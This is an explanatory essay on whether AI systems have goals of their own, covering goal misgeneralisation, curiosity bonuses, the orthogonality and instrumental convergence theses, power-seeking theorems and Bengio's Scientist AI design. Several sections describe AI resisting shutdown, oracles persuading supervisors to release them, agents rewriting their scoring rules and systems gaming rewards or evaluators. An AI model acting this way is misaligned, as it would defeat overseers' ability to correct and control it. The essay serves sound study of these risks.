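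Developers can also deliberately train an AI to have a particular goal. In the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic asks Claude to place "terminal value" on broad safety, which includes not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Safety should be a final goal, so that Claude's commitment to it doesn't depend on accepting Anthropic's arguments for it. Anthropic also hopes Claude will come to see safety as "an integral part of its own goals", so it evidently thinks a goal can be Claude's own even though Anthropic chose it. But it acknowledges that training may not produce the values the document describes.

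An AI system can acquire a goal nobody intended in two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first *goal misspecification*, in which people give a system a goal that poorly represents what they want. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

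The second, *goal misgeneralisation*, can happen even when developers reward the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted its behaviour in training equally well, and it had apparently learned the easier one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

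In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept collecting them well after it had enough.

Accidental preferences can also survive further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them to seek another. The retrained agents still valued features of their first target that the second one lacked. The agents also had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never been trained to choose between. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object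 a score for each agent. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, though those also go through several stages of training.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the larger worry that training will leave powerful systems with a mix of strange drives that earn high reward in training but lead to catastrophe elsewhere. The essay gives this concern real weight, but less than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

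### A formula for curiosity

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The field's term *intrinsic motivation* sounds very close to "motivations of its own". *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the psychological definition, doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". In AI, the term often refers to a bonus for exploring, which designers add because some tasks give reward so rarely that the agent would otherwise learn very little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a simple version that is high when the agent reaches a novel state.

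At each step, the environment gives the agent whatever task reward it has earned. The learning algorithm then calculates how novel the agent's situation is, for example from how often the agent has been there before. It multiplies that number by a weight, adds the result to the task reward, and adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high totals become more likely:

total reward = task reward + weight × novelty bonus

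Suppose the agent can enter one of two rooms. The first has a task reward of 1 and a novelty of 0, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a novelty of 3. If novelty has a weight of 0.5, the first room is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the second is worth 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent prefers the second. Each visit makes the second room more familiar, which lowers its novelty. When its novelty reaches 2, the rooms are worth the same, and below 2 the agent prefers the first.

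How long this takes depends on how fast novelty fades. If novelty equals 3 divided by the square root of the number of visits, including the next one, the second room is worth 1.5 on the first visit, 1.06 on the second and 0.87 on the third. The agent would visit the room twice and then turn to its task. With a weight of 0.3, the room would be worth only 0.9 on the first visit, and the agent would have no reason to enter.

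Designers usually fix this weight in advance and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They can also make it shrink over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why that may be necessary: some bonuses don't reliably fade as the agent learns about its surroundings, and a lasting bonus can draw it away from the best solution to its task. Suppose the bonus measures how badly the agent predicts what it sees, and the second room contains a television showing random static. The agent can't learn to predict static, so the room would stay worth 1.5 and the agent would keep going back.

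The designer wrote the formula and chose the weight, but that alone doesn't make this curiosity the designer's. Evolution produced human curiosity, and nobody concludes that the curiosity belongs to evolution. The word "intrinsic" doesn't show that the curiosity is the agent's, because, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains, it means only that the bonus is part of the agent's learning algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about Deep Blue, whose engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion at IBM, while the machine steered the chessboard. Similarly, the designer of a curious agent may want only a high score on the task, while the agent keeps going into the second room.

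A better reason for doubt is that the formula describes how the designer trained the agent, which may not match what the agent learned. The CoinRun agent got its reward for collecting coins but learned to go right. Similarly, an agent rewarded for novelty might learn to open doors, and keep opening them in a building it already knows. To find out whether it had become curious, researchers would have to switch off the novelty bonus and see what it explored.

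### Goals a system sets or keeps

An agent might reliably seek out novelty without representing any goal. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a compact representation of a target together with a function that measures progress towards it. They say that agents driven only by novelty bonuses do not represent goals in this way. They use *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. An autotelic robot arm might choose the target "red block on top of blue block", attempt it, check the result and reward itself if it had succeeded. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) does not count agents that follow instructions as autotelic, because they do not set their own goals.

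In practice, externally directed agents differ little from autotelic agents, which set their own goals. Colas and colleagues note that designers can often make an externally directed agent autotelic by moving the process that generates goals inside it. If that process picks at random from a hundred block arrangements that the designer listed, the agent sets its own goals only in a weak sense. An agent that came up with goals its designer had never thought of would have a better claim to motivations of its own.

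*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) proposes an agent that starts with rules but no goals. By observing its own behaviour, the agent can come to see itself as if it were pursuing a goal. It acquires that goal only if it then adopts it and shapes its later behaviour to fit. For example, a cleaning robot might notice that its rules always bring it back to the charger and begin to plan its routes around getting there.

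A goal might also be a system's own because the system would keep it after reflection. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and could rewrite itself to want happiness. It correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and would never want to change back. But it declines, because it judges the change by what it wants now and predicts that there would be fewer cubes. The same AI might well get rid of a curiosity drive if it had one, since it could estimate how useful a piece of information was likely to be and investigate only when that justified the effort.

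This works neatly because Yudkowsky and Soares give their AI a single clear goal by which it judges everything. It is much harder to say which drives a system would keep if it had many that conflicted. They also accept that language models might come to value some of their instrumental strategies for their own sake, as people do. The debate about instrumental convergence includes whether intelligent systems would generally protect their goals.

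### Which "own" a prediction needs

We can often predict how a system will handle its next request from the request and the system's capability. But to predict what it will do when the user changes the request or tells it to stop, we need to know whether it has any goal that persists across instructions. That prediction doesn't depend on who put the goal there. For example, an agent that always runs to the right will do so whether or not its designer intended it.

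The source of a goal matters more in unfamiliar situations. If the system learned the goal its developers intended, their description of that goal is a reasonable guide to new cases. If it learned a proxy, the same description will fail when the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. The CoinRun agent's designers could have predicted where it would go in training by assuming that it wanted the coin, but the same assumption would have misled them about most of the test levels. To predict better, they would have had to identify what always occurred together in training and test those things separately.

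An AI system that runs for months without instructions may replace its current goal within a week, so predicting its behavior requires knowing how it generates goals. If a system can rewrite itself, one needs to know which goals it would keep on reflection, because it may remove the drives it has now.

None of these predictions requires knowing whether the system feels desire. If its feelings affected its behaviour, an observer could in principle describe that effect without knowing that the system felt anything. Felt desire matters more directly to whether people would harm the system by frustrating its goals.

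## Does great intelligence bring particular motivations with it?

We can probably infer very little about a system's final goals from the fact that it is superintelligent. We may be able to infer more about its instrumental goals, because money, information and staying switched on are useful for many different purposes. How much more depends on how its makers gave it its goals and how much power it could realistically gain.

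### Any intelligence with almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible agents almost anywhere on it. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or might want to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

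The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false" for reasons like these. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to consult, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

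Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this for some goal must believe that no efficient algorithm could pursue it, that a society with huge resources and a million years could not build such an algorithm, and that a rich society determined to achieve the goal directly could not do so. The last point is less helpful than it looks, because a society that counted sand grains to avoid a punishment would be pursuing the goal only as a means. Such a society would still show that intelligence can serve a pointless goal as well as a sensible one.

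All this concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who show only that an intelligent agent with bad goals is possible and then reason as if such agents were likely. Bostrom did not claim that every combination of intelligence and goals would be equally easy to build. Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals.

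The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn everything about what is good without being motivated to pursue it. Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that it pursues a goal even though nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

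Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be highly intelligent, in the sense of being very good at planning.

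### The general and the foot soldier

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence don't have this narrow notion of intelligence in mind. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises, first that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like a human's but more of it, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal.

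They compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose it to win the war.

According to Müller and Cannon, neither meaning of intelligence makes both premises true. A superintelligence with the general's kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so orthogonality is doubtful. If it has the soldier's kind, it is doubtful that it would be dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would need to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of bank robbery could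 not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants titanium cubes and judges new goals in the same way. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips would therefore usually keep that goal. Häggström gives one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the first AI agrees, the more powerful one promises to make a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

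In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes the same point by distinguishing ability from motive. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher without wanting to act on them. The military analogy supports this reply better than it supports Müller and Cannon. Their general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal to serve the same final goal.

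Häggström's reply assumes that the AI has a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not simply see that ecosystems are more worthwhile than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so could not have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He later admitted that this is slightly circular, since the theory he is defending already includes such fixed goals.

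People often seem to lack such goals, and revise even their deepest aims. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better answer is that designers choose the reward in reinforcement learning, and can train a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some programs playing a racing game have learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. However, experiments with the game CoinRun showed that a system may learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Dung also leaves open whether every reward could produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence.

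### Would a superintelligence find out what is right?

A more ambitious objection is that moral truths exist and a superintelligence would discover them and act on them. This requires three views, which Häggström together calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": *moral realism* (there are objective moral truths), *moral cognitivism* in his sense (any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them) and *moral internalism* (anyone who knows them is moved to act accordingly).

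*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defends something close to this. It argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover truths like these by reasoning, it can also discover moral truths, and would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The essay puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50%. It also argues that people should act as if realism were true even if it may not be, since nothing matters if it is false, and adds this to the odds in realism's favour. That is a mistake, because a reason for people to act as if there were moral truths would not help a machine to find any.

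Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung argues that even if both views are correct, they do not guarantee a moral superintelligence. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements when she says that something is wrong. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement.

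Dung's reply applies to the premise in *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* that moral beliefs constrain final goals. A defender could answer that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement would lack some knowledge, and so would not be fully superintelligent. But the defender would also have to show that this knowledge is needed for planning, persuasion or engineering, because otherwise a machine without it would be just as dangerous.

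The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a connection of roughly this kind. According to Dung, Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. In a summary of his own paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong gives opposing examples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who did support the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. Great scientists have human emotions and upbringings as well as intelligence, so they are a poor guide to machines that have only intelligence. They may be a slightly better guide to language models, which learn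 from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about right and wrong.

A superintelligence that discovered the moral truth might still kill everyone. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the AI would have a strong moral reason to replace them with something more efficient. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed devoting almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for us. The Alignment Forum essay accepts the harsher conclusion that if killing us is objectively good, we should not try to prevent it.

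Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goals as a path that may settle somewhere. If orthogonality holds, the path could settle on almost any goals, and if the Tall Order holds, it can settle only on a single set of moral goals. There might also be an intermediate case, with a few dozen sets of goals on which the path could settle. Designers would then need to find out which sets are good and start the AI near one of those.

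### Different goals, similar means

Two agents with unrelated final goals may still want many of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to try to understand and improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification.

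Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so.

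His reasons hold only under certain conditions. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, but a program that can copy itself may have no reason to prefer one copy's survival over another's. It has more reason to preserve its goal, since a copy with a different goal would work for something else. But it might still change its goal to win the trust of others, or drop part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. More intelligence is usually useful too, but it also takes resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its brain because it no longer needs as much of it.

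Bostrom's argument becomes alarming when applied to resources, because even an AI with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might keep using them after it had reached the goal. If it maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), it can always become slightly more confident that it has succeeded by using more resources to count the paperclips again. It would stop only if checking had some disadvantage or it had something better to do. Both would normally be true of a real system, so the example is a better guide to an idealised maximiser than to any particular machine.

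### One future or three

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals might still be able to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent can accept being shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and later choose between outcomes B, C and D. If the observer treats the agent's values for the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values most. The agent will stay on if that outcome is B, C or D, which has probability 3/4, even though it places no value on staying on for its own sake.

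The draws don't have to be independent, as long as swapping the labels of the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. But this is a strong assumption about how goals are distributed, and it can fail in several ways.

The agent might not care about the differences between B, C and D, which could be, for example, paperclips in three different shades. A single draw then sets the value of all three, and the probability that the agent stays on falls to 1/2. The observer's prediction therefore depends on how she divides the future into outcomes, and she may not know which differences matter to the agent.

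Its designers might also have trained it to value accepting shutdown. Suppose the values of B, C and D are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but A's is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. If A has value *a*, all three alternatives are worse with probability *a*³. This averages about 0.74 over that range, so the agent now stays on only about 26% of the time.

Finally, trying to avoid shutdown might be risky. In the earlier example, with four values spread evenly between 0 and 1, if half of all attempts fail and lead to an outcome worth 0, the agent will resist only when half the value of its best alternative exceeds the value of A. The best of three such values averages 3/4, half of which is 3/8, so the probability that it resists is 3/8. This is half the original figure, even though the distribution of the agent's goals hasn't changed.

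### How much can we predict if we don't know the goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies a much more general version of the problem. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among those outcomes. He gives complete indifference probability zero but rules out no other goals in advance.

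If one option lets an agent do everything a second option does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, so that it could improve on any result available under the second, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly meets the first condition, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing. Free information does too, since the agent can always ignore it.

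The prediction can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as real choices usually do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with value 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with value 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The two agents choose differently, so ranking one option above the other by power would not predict both choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could reliably predict what random agents will choose, unless we know more about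 where their goals come from.

The prediction is stronger still when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find that chance attractive, unless they already had good prospects or the attempt had serious drawbacks. An AI with many rivals of similar strength would be harder to predict, because seeking power might be dangerous or rule out other things it wanted. Tarsney does not argue that actual AI systems will have anything like random goals. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, and that it would be most useful to know whether such an agent would try when success was unlikely and failure would have serious consequences for it.

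Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs much more than the claim that power would help agents to achieve many different goals. According to him, it also needs the claims that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help him to achieve many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

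In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) applies this criticism to attempts to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad points out that neither is the same as disempowering humanity. He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Turner and colleagues show that any desirable reward function could be transformed into many undesirable ones, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. The case of A, B, C and D had the same weakness, because modest training in favour of A reversed the prediction.

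Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overcome humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning, and with little understanding of morality. In his 2026 paper he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model which he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, since Dung's professor would have given the same answer.

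Thorstad seems right that no theorem so far shows that AI agents would probably seek total power. But the more limited results still matter, because people rely on being able to switch a system off if they find something wrong with it. A system that avoided shutdown would be a serious problem even if it did not seek total power.

### Machines that never evolved

In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Natural selection gave humans and other social animals that drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI has no such history, so on this view it would not want to dominate anyone unless someone built the desire in.

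Bostrom agrees with much of this. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, reputation or its own survival for their own sake. He also quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. But he replies that an agent can have a reason to survive without a survival instinct. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

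The reply rebuts the claim that AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that the reason would be strong. A robot that wanted only to deliver the coffee wouldn't object to being switched off afterwards, or to a second robot taking over halfway, whereas a frightened animal would resist in both cases. So we should expect an AI without evolved drives to give up its existence easily if its work is finished or something else will finish it, and perhaps not otherwise.

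Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, takes the contrast with evolution much further, arguing that a superintelligence that people designed would eventually stop doing anything. His example is an AI that solves a puzzle by sliding eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. It scores 100 points for putting them in order, minus one for each step. But if it can rewrite its own scoring rule, it can give every arrangement an infinite score. No solution can beat that, so it rewrites the rule and leaves the tiles where they are.

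Menezes argues that evolved superintelligences would not go this way, because selection would keep favouring those that persisted, and that they would therefore be dangerous to humans. Designed ones would be dangerous only while they were clever enough to do harm but not to get past whatever protected their scoring rule. He concludes, oddly, that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it prolongs this period and gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process of its own.

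Menezes thinks that no protection could last, since a superintelligence could by definition find a way round anything people devise. That doesn't follow from the definition. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses so well that no superintelligence could beat her, and some protections might be just as impossible to defeat.

More seriously, Menezes lets the AI judge the new scoring rule by the new rule. Under the rule it has when it decides, spending one step on the rewrite and leaving the tiles out of order scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. An AI that wants the tiles in order would therefore leave its rule alone, for the same reason that Häggström's AI sticks to paperclips. Menezes's conclusion fits an AI that wants a high score and doesn't care how it gets it. Training might well produce such a system. But if it also cared about its future score, it would have a reason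 to make sure, before it stopped acting, that no one could change the rule back.

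## Could a superintelligence work without goals of its own?

A superintelligence could probably answer questions without wanting anything, though this is untested because nobody has built one. It is less clear that people could get much use out of it without building an agent around it, or that they would be content with only asking it questions.

### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts powerful AI systems into four types, or "castes". A *tool* is a system not designed to pursue goals. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues broad objectives in the world on its own, possibly for years. Most of the everyday examples in this table come from a commenter on *Superintelligence 15*, another guide for the book's reading group.

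| Type | What people want from it | What it does unprompted | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A particular function | Usually nothing | Spreadsheet |
| Oracle | An answer | Nothing between questions | Search engine |
| Genie | A completed command | Chooses the steps, then stops | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Progress towards an objective | Decides what to do and when | Automated trading system |

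The types overlap. An oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent that has goals but can act only by giving answers. A genie ordered to run a company well for thirty years is hard to distinguish from a sovereign. Bostrom also points out that all the types could ultimately achieve the same things, because each could do the others' work. For instance, people could carry out an oracle's instructions.

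The guide suggests separating how much a system pursues goals from how much say people have in what it does. For example, an AI that endlessly turned scientific papers into books for general readers, without trying to achieve anything, would have no goals and little supervision.

Bostrom doubts that oracles are inherently safe. If an oracle is a confined agent, it may have a reason to escape. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a skilled oracle might trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. It mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a text channel can be enough to cause trouble. One remedy in the paper is to reward the oracle only when a device erases its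 answer before anyone reads it, so that it gains nothing by persuading the reader.

Bostrom's doubts about tools concern how they would find their answers. Programmers usually know roughly how ordinary software reaches a result, but a superintelligent tool would search a vast range of possible solutions by itself. It might find one that does harm in a way nobody thought to rule out. The search might also become sophisticated enough to make plans of its own, such as getting more computers to finish the job. He describes a program that searched for a circuit that could produce a regular oscillation without a component engineers would have thought essential. The circuit it found worked as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. This is a good example of an unforeseen solution, but it doesn't show a search turning into an agent.

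### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence would be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, he pictured it as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task. In one of his examples, a service could translate better than any human while having no plans beyond the text it was given. AI services would also develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything.

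Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo, which were separate programs, and there was no reason to write one that did both jobs. Services like these would be safer than a general agent, which would need something like a human structure of goals and desires to act on its own.

The argument about separate programs is weaker now that one language model can translate, write code and prove theorems. But a system with broad skills can still do narrow jobs, and Drexler revised his account to reflect this. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes an arrangement in which some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and further systems carry out parts of it within set limits. Such an organisation could do very ambitious things without any one part having an ambitious goal, but it would remain safe only as long as people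 kept choosing the plans.

### What a Scientist AI would estimate

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues propose a more detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. Its *world model* generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its *inference machine* then averages over these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

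Suppose there are two equally likely theories about a new drug. In one, it works and 80% of patients recover. In the other, it does nothing and 50% recover. The first three patients all recover. The chance of that is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the drug works and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it doesn't, so the probability that it works rises from 50% to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 80%. The probability that the next patient recovers is then about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The Scientist AI would output 0.74 without recommending the drug, whereas a system rewarded for sales might learn to give a higher number.

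An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, which may be false or self-serving. The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that a drug works" as an observation to explain. One possible explanation is that the drug works, and another is that the writer sells it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, means of acting and goal-directedness to escape human control, so taking away any one of these would remove most of the danger. They try to eliminate goal-directedness, and they limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities. They define goal-directedness as an arbitrary preference for one outcome over another. A classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category does. By that standard, a hospital scanner tuned to miss as few tumours as possible is slightly goal-directed,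 so a small degree of goal-directedness is clearly not enough to make a system dangerous.

They expect that no goals will form, for several reasons. Training only adjusts the system's parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the initial assumptions, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't easily pursue a long plan. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which keeps the answer's influence out of the prediction.

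The claim about a single correct answer has an exception. If a question assumes something the data rule out, the probability of each answer becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer fits equally well. Bengio and colleagues propose checking for such questions. A real neural network would also only approximate the correct probabilities. The researchers expect more computing power to bring it closer, making it more accurate and safer, but this expectation comes from a research plan, not an experimental result. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though its training objective was good.

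### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, addresses this gap between the ideal predictor and the one that training produces. It calls a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To get one, developers must never favour a version of the predictor because of what happened after people used it. They may not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true, because a predictor can score well on that test by influencing events. They can still record what happened and use it as ordinary data for training a later version.

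The whole system may still need to act, so Bengio and colleagues put any agency into surrounding code, called a *scaffold*, which people can read and audit. When a user asks a question, the scaffold gets an answer from the predictor in the form of a probability. It then uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk by more than a set threshold.

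They measure risk in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the harm happens and the probability that it doesn't. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2.3, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds slightly more to the probability of harm. The measure works well for catching answers that make an unlikely disaster much more likely, but it is less suitable when disaster is already a serious possibility.

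The paper also proves an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with this check in place. Suppose that among untrained predictors that are about equally far from the right answers, at most one in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common within any such group. Then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Nobody can directly compute either of the two assumed numbers for a real system.

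The argument therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. Dangerous predictors must be rare to begin with, and training must not favour them, even by accident. The data and initial assumptions must be neutral, meaning that nobody has selected them to make honest conclusions lead to harm. The answers that pass the check must not together cause serious harm, even with a perfect predictor. The system also needs a way to label every record as an observation or somebody's claim. The paper gives requirements for this labelling but no finished method.

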